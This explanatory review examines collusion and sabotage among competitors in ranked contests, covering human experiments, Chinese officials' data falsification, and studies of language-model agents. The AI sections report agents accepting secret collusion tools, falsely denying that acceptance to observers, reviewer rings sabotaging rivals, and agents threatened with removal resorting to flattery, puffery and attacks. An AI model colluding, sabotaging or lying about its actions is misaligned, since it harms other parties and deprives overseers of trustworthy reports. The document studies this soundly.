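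The researchers offered an agent one of two tools to share with a partner of its choice. One was a private communication channel, and the other gave both partners secret advice on strategy. In the standard offer, the researchers told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools in five other ways. The table gives the percentage of offers four of the models accepted, first for the channel and then for the advice.

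| Wording of the offer | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neutral, but still private and exclusive | 58 / 90 | 100 / 49 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| No mention that the game's designer offers it | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 52 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| No statement that it is unfair | 0 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
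| Raises ethical concerns | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 55 |
| Raises ethical concerns and warns of penalties | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 35 |

The two models that had refused the unfair tools often accepted them when they were described neutrally. They accepted harmless tools described in similar terms only 0–37% of the time, so they were not agreeing to anything that sounded neutral. But because a private channel is legitimate in many games, accepting one after a neutral description is weaker evidence of willingness to cheat than accepting one labelled unfair.

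Another control offered useful tools that were available to every player. Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of these, which suggests that it had refused the unfair tools because they were unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds, so its refusals may reflect a more general reluctance to accept tools.

Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximize survival and points but left the scoring rules in place. The eight open-weight models still accepted every offer they had accepted before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%, so that instruction was an important part of why these two models accepted.

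Accepting a tool did not always lead to an alliance. When GPT-4.1 accepted an offer, an alliance resulted only 3% of the time for secret advice and 30% of the time for a channel. GPT-4.1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the secret advice, and Claude refused every invitation.

To test the effect of alliances, the researchers had four small open-weight models play whole games with and without the tools. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About 74% of their 1,869 messages contained an agreement not to challenge each other. The private-channel results are better evidence than the secret-advice results that agents reach such agreements on their own, because the secret advice explicitly told partners not to challenge each other.

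The other players did worse in both games. On a scale where 1 means everyone scores equally, the channel lowered equality from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and their total scores barely rose after that.

Four newer models differed in how often they accepted the channel when it was described as unfair. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it in 6% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 10%, and Claude Opus 5 in every trial. All four always accepted it under the neutral description. Zeng and Rudzicz later asked agents whether they had accepted a secret tool, and 72 of 456 answers were false denials. Nearly all of these came when the agent had been told that the observer could not check the record. Claude Opus 5 never falsely denied accepting a secret tool. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied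 accepting fair tools, so its denials were not specific to collusion.

### Reviewers whose own papers compete

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a contest in which the contestants evaluate one another. At large AI conferences, authors often have to review papers that compete with their own. A reviewer may help their own paper by giving a competing paper a low score, or may help a friend by giving the friend's paper a high one.

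In the language-model part of the study, 50 agents wrote and reviewed papers for ten rounds. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the conference accepted the top 27% by average score. Reviewers could score honestly, but sometimes they could also score a rival two levels too low or give an ally the top score. The conference audited 1% of dishonest reviews and suspended each reviewer it caught for two rounds.

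In some versions, ten of the agents were split into two "rings" of five allies and instructed to maximize the whole ring's acceptances. In a control, ring members still knew who their allies were but were instructed to count only their own papers. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the option, under a fixed limit on submissions.

| Reviewer | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
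|---|---|---|
| In a conference without rings | 12% | 14% |
| Outside the rings, in a conference with rings | 12% | 13% |
| Ring member counting all the ring's papers | 75% | 30% |
| Ring member counting only its own papers | 39% | 26% |

Ring members gave allies the top score in about 94–96% of cases, even when instructed to count only their own papers. The agents knew there was a 90% chance of another round, so they may have expected their allies to reciprocate.

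Part of the increase in sabotage follows from the ring's shared goal. When a reviewer pushes an accepted paper below the cutoff, a rejected paper takes its place. Suppose that 100 rejected papers are equally likely to be the replacement and that each agent wrote one of them. For the same risk of punishment, a reviewer acting alone gains a 1% chance of an acceptance, while a member of a ring of five gains a 5% chance of one for the ring.

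The control removed this reason, but ring members still sabotaged rivals more often than other reviewers did. The gap shrank to 44% of its original size for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. A numerical agent that calculated its best choice showed no such effect, with a sabotage rate of 14% inside the rings and 17% outside. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to in-group bias, which other researchers have also found in language models. The experiment shows that telling an agent about its allies made it more hostile to outsiders, but does not identify what in the instructions or the model's training caused this.

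Sabotage did not always make the selected papers worse. In the DeepSeek conferences without rings, the total true quality of accepted papers was 8% higher when reviewers could sabotage than when everyone had to be honest, possibly because authors submitted more papers. Authors chose to submit nothing 7% of the time when sabotage was possible, compared with 13% when it wasn't.

Li and colleagues also used numerical agents to study how often allies would meet in much larger conferences. If a paper has R reviewers, its author has m allies and the pool contains A − 1 other reviewers, the expected number of allies among the paper's reviewers is

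E = R × m / (A − 1)

For a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000, E is 4 × 19 / 9,999, or 0.0076. The chance of getting at least one ally is about 0.8%, and an ally's top score changes the decision less than a third of the time. The ring therefore gained acceptance for only 0.24% of its papers by colluding.

A large group makes collusion difficult only if its members cannot choose whom they judge. If reviewers can ask for particular papers, and each of 19 allies has a 10% chance of getting the paper it asks for, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%, however large the pool is. In the simulation, the ring then gained acceptance for 43% of its papers by colluding. At a 30% chance per ally, the figure was 71%.

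### From simulated games to deployed agents

These experiments can establish cause and effect within a game because they change one feature at a time, such as how a tool is described or whether there are allies. The results also show that a model that refuses an offer may still accept the same opportunity when it is worded differently.

These two studies cannot show how often agents collude in deployment. In both, agents chose from a list of options that included collusion, whereas a deployed agent would usually have to think of it, find a partner and carry it out. The stakes were points or simulated acceptances, and deception is part of the rules of Liar's Bar, so an agent may treat an offered advantage as another move in the game. But deployed agents may communicate more freely and meet more often, which could make collusion easier.

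Research on pricing shows that collusion depends heavily on the conditions under which agents compete. In one well-known simulation, two identical learning programs took about 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) tested agents that had already learned a strategy and then met unfamiliar opponents for a limited time. When the sellers had equal costs, all three types of agent, including language models, could still collude even though each agent chose its strategy in its own interest. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion for one of the two types that were not language models.

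Sellers who agree to fix prices are tempted to break the agreement, much as colluding competitors in a tournament are. If unequal costs hinder collusion in tournaments as they do among sellers, agents with different abilities or costs should find it harder to collude than copies of one model. A test closer to real deployment would give agents ordinary work and ordinary ways to communicate, vary whether they compete and whether they will meet again, and not suggest an alliance to them.

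## When do ranked competitors harm one another?

A contestant can rise in a ranking by making a rival do worse. Theory predicts that such sabotage, like effort, grows with the prize spread. Saboteurs hide what they do, so most of the direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

### Sabotage in the laboratory

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), Harbring and Irlenbusch paid 336 students to play a game in groups of one employer and three workers. In each round the employer offered a total wage of 300 or 600 points and chose how much more, if any, the worker with the highest output would receive than the other two. With 300 points and the widest spread, that worker received 228 points and the others received 36 each.

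Each worker then chose an amount of effort, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, which lowered the output of the other two workers. Workers lost points for both, and more for sabotage. Luck could add or subtract up to 60 units of output. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds.

The table shows how behaviour changed when the employer replaced equal pay with a contest.

| Prize spread | Extra effort per worker | Extra sabotage per worker | Change in output per worker |
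|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.1 | 4.4 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 13.4 | 5.3 | +2.8 |
| 144 | 17.6 | 6.4 | +4.9 |
| 192 | 20.9 | 8.2 | +4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, but less than half as steeply as theory predicts. Output hardly rose, because sabotage by each worker's two rivals offset most of the gain from effort. At the widest spread, a worker produced 20.9 more units through effort but lost about 16 more to sabotage. None of the changes in output was statistically significant.

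The prize does not explain all of the sabotage. In the main version of the experiment, workers in a contest chose 11.0 units of sabotage on average, but workers on equal pay still chose 5.7, although it reduced their points and could not win them anything. Harbring and Irlenbusch used neutral wording in this version, asking workers to choose "number A" and "number B", so some may not have thought of number B as doing harm.

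Another version described the players as an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the change came under equal pay, where sabotage fell from 5.7 to 2.3. In contests it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be due to chance. Because this version changed both the description of the players and the name for sabotage, the word "sabotage" may not have caused the whole effect.

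Communication made a bigger difference. When all four players could send messages that everyone in the group could read, sabotage fell to 4.4 and output per worker more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. One reason is that groups often agreed to replace the contest with equal pay, which employers chose in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% without messages. The published version of *Sabotage in Tournaments* says that communication can curb sabotage when players agree on flat prizes and higher output. The benefit also depended on players having more rounds to play together, since the effects on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round.

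A higher total wage made workers try harder but did not reduce sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that workers can repay a generous employer by trying harder, which also improves their chance of winning, or by giving up sabotage, which reduces it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a survey in which workers reported less help from colleagues when promotion incentives were strong. They also describe a study by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta of a football rule change that increased the reward for winning. After the change, teams used more forwards and took more shots, but they also used more defenders and received more yellow cards. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared these matches with the same teams' matches in another competition, where the reward had not changed.

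### Who gets sabotaged

In this experiment, each student's sabotage hit both rivals equally, but colleagues who know one another can choose whom to sabotage. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) shows that such targeted sabotage can stop a tournament from selecting the most able contestant.

Suppose that A, B and C compete for one promotion and A is more likely to win than B. C has to beat both of them. Lowering A's output by one unit helps C more than lowering B's by one unit, because C will probably beat B anyway. If sabotaging either rival takes the same effort, C gains by shifting sabotage from B to A until the two are equally likely to win. A and B treat their own rivals the same way. If everyone sabotages every rival, all three must end up with the same chance of winning.

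The table shows an example based on Münster's model. The prize is 100, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.7. Effort and sabotage both cost C twice as much as they cost A or B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Output lost to sabotage | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cost of effort and sabotage | 22.5 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
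| Average gain from taking part | 10.8 | 10.8 | 22.1 |

With the same effort and no sabotage, C would win only 18% of the time. Sabotage makes the promotion effectively random, even though the evaluator measures output accurately.

In the last row of the table, A and B win no more often than C but spend twice as much, so they gain less from competing. If each could earn 15 elsewhere, they would leave and C would be promoted unopposed. Münster shows that this can make a tournament certain to select one of the least able competitors. An employer could keep A and B by paying everyone to take part, but would then pay C more than necessary.

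This result requires at least three contestants, since with two there is no choice of victim, and they must know who the strongest rival is. Their abilities must also not differ too much. In this example, their chances of winning stay equal only while C's costs are at most 2.5 times those of A and B. Above that, nobody sabotages C, and A and B remain more likely to win. In Münster's model, sabotage by others can narrow an able contestant's lead over a weaker one but cannot reverse it. Tournaments therefore select weaker contestants only when stronger ones do not enter, which also depends on how quickly the costs of effort rise.

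Which contestant attracts the most sabotage also depends on how the damage from separate attacks combines. Münster assumes that each saboteur's damage simply adds to everyone else's. Kong-Pin Chen had assumed in 2003 that each further attack on the same victim does less damage, and found that the contestant with the highest expected output did not necessarily attract the most sabotage.

Some contestants are also easier to harm. A newcomer who depends on colleagues for information loses more from each unhelpful answer. Münster's model predicts that the least vulnerable contestants will win most often, even if they are not the most productive. He notes that this fits psychological research on workplace bullying, which has found that victims include both unusually conscientious people and unassertive people.

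### Chinese cities that avoid a rival's firms

Sabotage includes withholding help. When a city government hires a construction firm from another city, it adds to that city's output and tax revenue. A mayor who is competing with the other city's mayor for promotion therefore has a reason to hire someone else.

Fang and colleagues model this choice. A mayor divides a budget between projects from the home city and projects from a rival's city. All projects raise the home city's growth equally in the short run, but some are better in the long run. Each project from the rival's city also helps the rival's growth figures, an effect called a spillover. If project quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both cities, the model gives

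share for the rival's city = ½ × (1 − spillover × value of winning × g)

Here the value of winning is the weight the mayor puts on beating this rival relative to the long-run quality of the projects. As in the basic tournament model, g measures how likely a near tie is, and it is largest when the two mayors have similar prospects.

Without a spillover or a contest, the mayor would take half the projects from each city. If the product of the three terms is 0.2, the rival's city gets 40%. The mayor then accepts home projects with a quality just over 0.4 but rejects the rival's projects with a quality just under 0.6.

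To test the model, Fang and colleagues collected 3.8 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and records of firms' investments in firms in other cities. They estimated each mayor's yearly chance of promotion from characteristics such as age, education, time in office and political connections. They treated two mayors in the same province as close rivals if their estimated chances were similar.

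Cities did less business with each other when their mayors had similar chances of promotion. In the study's 2023 summary, Fang and colleagues report that when the gap between two mayors' chances widened by 10 percentage points, a city gave about 3% more contracts to firms from the other city. That is roughly two more contracts a year, since an average pair of cities in the same province had about 60. Investment between the cities rose by about 4%.

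Governments' usual preference for local firms cannot easily explain the result, because Fang and colleagues compare the same pair of cities in different years. A lasting preference, whether due to jobs, familiarity or corruption, would lower the number of contracts in every year, whichever mayors were in office. The result also held when they adjusted for lasting differences between the mayors who awarded the contracts.

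Differences between types of firms also suggest a political motive. When the gap between the mayors widened by 10 points, investment rose by more than 20% for firms owned by local governments, but by only about 3% for private firms and 4% for firms owned by the central government. Firms that answer to a mayor have good reason to consider the mayor's career, while home bias among managers would not obviously produce this pattern.

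Provincial borders provide another test, because mayors in different provinces rarely compete for the same post. A 10-point wider gap was associated with 3% more contracts and 10% more investment among neighbouring cities in the same province. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect among neighbours on opposite sides of a provincial border. Nor did they find one among all pairs of cities in different provinces, but those pairs had only about one contract a year, so there was little business for rivalry to reduce.

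Some other results fit the model less well. In a mayor's last year in office, when promotion should matter most, a 10-point gap changed the number of contracts by only 1.8%, compared with 3.7% a year earlier. The gap also mattered more between mayors from the same political faction, who should have had less reason to hurt each other. The model allows for both patterns but does not predict them. Faster growth did not clearly improve a mayor's chance of promotion in these data either. Fang and colleagues argue that superiors compare growth between rivals, which a city's own growth rate does not capture. Mayors may also have believed growth mattered more than it did.

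The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that rivalry between mayors modestly reduced business between their cities. It does not measure how much worse the chosen firms were, so the harm to the public is unknown.

### AI agents told that the loser will be removed

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether competition makes AI agents behave badly towards one another. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds, and each could read what the others had written. In the competitive version, the instructions described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner. They told each agent that its first priority was the task, and that the loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform".

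Another AI model scored the answers for four kinds of behaviour:

- puffery, or exaggerated claims about one's own work;
- inflammatory language;
- aggressive criticism of other agents;
- flattery of the judge or other agents.

In a third version, a neutral judge commented on the quality of every answer after each round. The table compares the three versions. Its quality column gives the share of correct answers for the search questions, and the average accuracy of factual claims, from 0 to 1, for the other tasks.

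| Task | Version | Quality | Answers drifted off topic | Competitive behaviour (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 15% | 0.07 |
| | Competition | 0.20 | 30% | 0.19 |
| | Competition with neutral judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Competition | 0.10 | 18% | 1.15 |
| | Competition with neutral judge | 0.21 | 5% | 0.55 |
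| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 15% | 0.27 |
| | Competition | 0.26 | 81% | 1.18 |
| | Competition with neutral judge | 0.36 | 9% | 0.71 |

Competitive behaviour increased in all three tasks, but much more in the two open-ended ones, which had no single right answer. Factual accuracy fell by about half or more in those two tasks, while the share of correct answers to the search questions fell only slightly.

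The neutral judge reduced competitive behaviour and restored some of the lost factual accuracy, but it halved the share of correct answers to the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest the judge's comments made the agents agree too soon and discouraged the guesses that hard searches require. A biased judge, which favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, increased flattery.

Only part of this behaviour is sabotage. Puffery, the most common behaviour, is closer to falsification because it inflates an agent's own work. Aggressive criticism could hurt a rival's standing, but the agents had no way to damage one another's answers. They came closer to sabotage in a version where they voted for the worst answer. Competitive behaviour in the debate itself fell, but as the rounds went on, the agents explained their votes more aggressively and more often criticized a rival to protect themselves.

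In Murphy's *Agent Island* (2026), the rules require agents to eliminate one another. Seven models play each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, argue publicly to stay in the game, and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models.

In one published example, a player told the group that two rivals were using almost identical phrases and were probably coordinating. Three of the other four players voted the accuser out, and all three said the accusation lacked substance. One of them had privately agreed with each of the other two not to vote against each other. Two of the three also mentioned such agreements when explaining their votes, so an operator who read the explanations could see that allies had voted out a player who had accused some of them.

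Unlike targeted sabotage in Münster's model, the votes did not make the players' chances equal. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, when equal chances would have given it 14%. The anonymous names may have helped it, because rivals could not recognize the strongest model by reputation. Persuading others is also the skill the game rewards, so the strongest player may be the best at avoiding elimination.

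Eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to vote for a finalist from their own developer. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and not statistically clear for Anthropic's, Google's or xAI's. The players did not know one another's developers, so they may have been responding to a familiar style of argument.

### Disposition or obedience?

An agent that attacks its rivals after reading that losers will be removed might have a general tendency to attack rivals, or it might be playing the part that the instructions describe. *The Hunger Game Debate* cannot fully separate these explanations, because its competitive instructions introduced a single winner, an evaluator to impress and a threat of removal together. A version that instead threatened to remove any agent below a fixed standard would show how much of the effect came from rivalry.

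The wording of instructions affects how agents behave. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents tended to cooperate when the instructions described a non-zero-sum game with several rounds. The researchers caution that their results depend on the prompt and the model. In Zeng and Rudzicz's collusion games, GPT-4.1 mostly stopped accepting secret advice without the instruction to maximize points.

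Obedience explains only part of this behavior. Ma and colleagues told the agents to win but didn't tell them to boast or insult anyone, and models responded differently to the same instructions. Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 exaggerated most. In a larger group of ten models, ChatGPT-4o was the least competitive. The instructions seem to have triggered the competition, and each model's training seems to have influenced how it competed.

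Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, also found differences between models, using a simpler choice. Eight models divided points between themselves and another model. They could revise their choice after learning who was ahead, and again after seeing what the other model had supposedly chosen. One set of options was:

| Option | Points for the model choosing | Points for the other model |
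|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

Every option except A lowers the chooser's score and lowers the other model's score by more. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards the more destructive options as the game went on, even when this reduced its own score, while Grok 3 mini mostly played to maximize its own points. In another game, a Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its rival's score after the rival made an aggressive choice.

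The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B and justified it on ethical grounds, although A would have been better for both sides. In their follow-up questionnaire, Ma and colleagues told each agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked why it had competed too hard. o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42% and 2%. Since the debate was the same in both cases, these answers cannot be reliable reports of why the agents behaved as they did.

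Wording affects people as well as AI agents. Harbring and Irlenbusch's students also chose less sabotage when the instructions called it "sabotage". But the students' earnings depended on the result, while Murphy's agents received no explicit reward for winning. Murphy warns that the agents might behave differently if more were at stake.

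## Which remedies were tried, and what did they change?

Evaluators can try to reduce falsification, diverted effort or sabotage by changing how they measure performance or by changing the rules of the contest. China has mostly changed the measurement, by automating some of its monitoring and telling superiors to judge officials on more than growth. Researchers have studied rule changes, such as a smaller gap between prizes or separate groups of contestants, mainly through theory and small experiments.

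### Automatic air monitors

For years, each Chinese city's environmental bureau collected its own air pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Public doubts grew after the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings in 2008, which were typically higher than the official ones. The central government then ordered 74 heavily polluted cities to join an automatic national network by January 2013, and the rest to join by November 2014.

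*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the effects of the new system. Readings now reached the central government in real time, software flagged stations whose readings differed from those of their neighbours, and a daily average required 20 hours of data instead of 12. But the instruments for measuring PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same. A sudden jump in reported PM10 on the day a city joined would therefore suggest earlier under-reporting.

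After automation, reported PM10 across 123 cities jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the new average. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from US consulates showed no jump at that date, so the air itself had not become dirtier. The old reports had left out about a third of the pollution. Cities that joined before their deadline might have picked a clean season to hide the change, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that joined on the deadline.

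Officials seem to have falsified mainly the readings for PM10, which determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time. When monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not clearly change.

In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically clear in 33 of them, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities had under-reported more. If every city had left out the same share, their ranking would still have been correct. But if one city has a true level of 150 and reports 75, while another honestly reports 100, the dirtier city ranks as the cleaner one. As in the earlier calculations about inflated scores, a contest selects worst when the weakest contestants exaggerate most.

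Automation stopped officials from altering the readings, but they could still clean the air around the instruments. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite data to show that, after automation, pollution fell by 3.2% more near the monitors than farther away.

*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), the researchers' summary of this work, reports that the two kinds of place had followed similar trends before automation, and that the effect on citywide pollution was small and statistically insignificant. Local governments were largely open about what they were doing. Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that described special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions, dust control and limits on coal. Satellites also detected signs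 of industrial activity 10.1% less often within three kilometres of a monitor, and the air there became more humid, which would fit spraying water to settle dust.

The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before, and in cities whose leaders had promotion prospects above their province's average. The river study by He and colleagues also found more cleaning just upstream of monitors that officials could not tamper with. These results suggest that some officials stopped falsifying data and instead shifted their cleanup effort to the places being monitored.

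The evaluator still seems to have gained from the exchange. If a city's true pollution level is 100, leaving out 35% gives a reported level of 65, while cleaning only the area around the monitors by 3.2% gives about 97. This comparison is rough because the first estimate is for PM10 and the second is for finer particles. Even a 3% error can reverse the order of two similar cities. Most of the benefit also went to richer urban districts, which have more of the monitors.

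Yang and colleagues recommend adding satellite data, mobile monitors and reports from residents. Officials cannot give special treatment to the area around a monitor if they do not know where it will be.

### Judging officials on more than growth

The Party's notice of 9 December 2013 opposed ranking places by GDP but kept growth in the assessment. According to Xinhua's *China shifts away from GRP-obsessed assessments* (2013), it ruled out using local GDP and its growth as the only main measures of an official's work. The next day, according to Xinhua's *GDP-obsessed mode put on hold* (2013), the central authorities said they had not abandoned economic development and wanted to add criteria such as the environment, innovation, employment and income. Radio Free Asia's *China Sends Mixed Message on Economic Growth* said the department's own explanation seemed to undercut the notice.

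The poor south-western province of Guizhou, for example, cut the weight of GDP in its assessments from 20% to 12% for cities, 13% for counties with strong economies and 14% for those with weak ones (Li and Jia, 2013, *GDP to play smaller role in comprehensive evaluations*). An extra point of growth therefore earned an official 30–40% less credit. But the assessments' eight headings also included the size of the economy, investment and industrial development, which an official can raise with many of the same projects that increase GDP growth.

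Neither of the two early signs that the notice was working is good evidence. An analyst quoted in ChinaFile's *Local Governments Aim for Lower GDP Growth This Year* said that most local governments had lowered their growth targets in response to the new standards. But China's economy was slowing at the time, so they had another reason to lower them.

The other sign was that the provinces' combined GDP exceeded the national figure by 10.7% in 2013, down from 11% in 2012. MarketPulse reported this as the first narrowing in six years and linked it to the Party's new priorities. But the narrowing was tiny, and the notice appeared only three weeks before the end of 2013. (Both percentages are about twice the excess that Hsieh and colleagues calculated, perhaps because statisticians later revised the data.)

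All provinces received the notice at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group to compare them with. The provinces later changed their county assessments at different times, which allows a better test. In 2003, Anhui province in eastern China ranked 61 counties in a single group, mainly on GDP. By 2018 it had divided its counties into four categories, scored them on 15 measures with more weight on the environment, and rewarded the top five to seven in each. Comparing similar counties should produce more near ties and so more effort. Rewarding several kinds of success also lets each county compete at what it does best.

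In *Contest in Multitasking*, Zhang (2023) tested whether such changes raised both growth and environmental quality. He compared counties that provinces had classified as economic or ecological with other counties, before and after the change. The table shows the estimated differences in GDP for economic counties and in fine-particle pollution for ecological ones.

| | GDP, economic counties | Pollution, ecological counties |
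|---|---|---|
| Year before the change | +1% (not significant) | +6% |
| Year of the change | +2% | +5% |
| One year later | +3% | −7% |
| Two years later | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Three years later | +1% (not significant) | −5% |
| Four years later | +2% (not significant) | −6% |

The gain in GDP was no longer statistically significant after the second year. Pollution in ecological counties seems to have fallen later, but it was already moving differently from pollution elsewhere before the change, so the comparison may be misleading. Provinces also chose which counties to classify as economic or ecological, and may have picked ones that were about to improve anyway. The study is therefore only weak evidence that broader assessments work.

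Adding measures also gives officials more figures to falsify. The cases the Party published in June 2026 involved fiscal revenue, hidden debt and a water park presented as flood control. They were part of a national campaign on officials' understanding of good performance, which began in late February 2026 and had "basically concluded" by 24 August, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). The Party's leaders said at a meeting that the campaign had resolved prominent problems and regulated officials' conduct, but Xinhua reported no figures to check this against.

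Xi Jinping also called for better "differentiated" assessment. Judging a farming county on its soil and an industrial one on its factories would give officials in both less reason to build useless roads. It would also make the counties harder to rank against each other, so an evaluator would be less able to filter out shocks that affect both. As the measures fit each place more closely, officials compete less with each other and work more toward separate fixed targets.

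### Smaller and more numerous prizes

In theory, a smaller gap between prizes reduces sabotage but also reduces effort. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, tested this with professional vegetable packers in rural West Bengal, India. Workers packed produce in small groups for a fixed time, and the one with the best combined score for quantity and quality was paid more than the others. The three pay schemes had the same total prize money and differed only in how much more the winner received. Workers tried two of the schemes, with new partners each time, and then chose which of the two to work under.

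In some sessions an impartial expert scored the work. In others the workers scored one another, so they could undercount a rival's output or mark down its quality.

When experts scored the work, a wider prize spread made workers pack more but less carefully. Quality counted towards the score, so even a broader measure did not stop workers from diverting effort from quality to quantity. Nearly all of them preferred the wider spread when they had the choice. When workers scored one another, sabotage rose sharply with the spread, especially in the quality ratings, and offset the gain in productivity. Most workers then chose the more equal scheme, and they still avoided the wider spread when Dugar and Kamei raised the total prize money.

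The experiment therefore suggests that an employer can either narrow the prize spread and accept less effort, or keep it wide and stop rivals from scoring one another. Impartial scoring eliminated sabotage in the experiment because biased scoring was the only kind possible. It would not stop a worker from hiding a rival's tools or refusing to help.

Another option is to reward more than one contestant. In Münster's model, rivals concentrate their sabotage on the strongest contestant until everyone is equally likely to win. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) shows that extra prizes can redirect the sabotage towards weaker contestants, which makes it easier for the best to win.

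For example, suppose that A, B and C have expected outputs of 12, 10 and 8, that luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that B can lower one rival's output by 0.1.

| B's target | Gain in B's chance of coming first | Gain in B's chance of avoiding last place |
|---|---|---|
| A, the strongest | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |
| C, the weakest | 0.1 points | 1.0 points |

If only the winner gets a prize, B does best by attacking A. If the first two get equal prizes, B only has to avoid coming last, so it leaves A alone and attacks C, the rival most likely to push it into last place.

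The result depends on the kind of luck, and the gap between the second and third prizes has to be large enough relative to the gap between the first and second. Splitting a fixed budget also reduces effort. With three equally able contestants and the earlier cost of effort, a single prize of 10 draws an effort of 1.41 from each, while two prizes of 5 draw 0.71. The weakest contestant also becomes the main victim, which may be a poor way to treat newcomers whom an organization hopes to train. Huang and colleagues' analysis is theoretical, so it does not show whether real competitors would change their targets this way.

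### A shortlist

An evaluator can also use the ranking only to draw up a shortlist and then choose freely from it. *The Promotion Club* (Fan et al., 2026) studies this kind of arrangement.

The earlier examples can illustrate the trade-off. Ten contestants compete for a promotion worth 10. The effort column assumes that they are equally able, luck has a standard deviation of 2, and effort affects only who reaches the shortlist. The ability columns use the earlier case in which the standard deviation is 1 for true ability and 2 for score inflation.

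| Size of shortlist | Effort | Expected ability if the final choice is random | Expected ability if the evaluator can identify the ablest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary tournament) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| 10 (no ranking) | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |

A shortlist of three reduces effort by about 30%, because reaching it gives only a one-in-three chance of promotion. The incentive to falsify or sabotage falls by the same proportion. An evaluator who can examine the three candidates closely and recognize the best nearly doubles the expected ability of the person promoted. But picking at random, or picking a friend who is no more able than the others, gives a worse result than promoting the top scorer.

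Bramoullé and Huremović found evidence of favouritism in the promotion of China's provincial leaders. This is discouraging, because letting superiors choose freely from a shortlist would give them more room for favouritism.

### Keeping opponents out of each other's ranking

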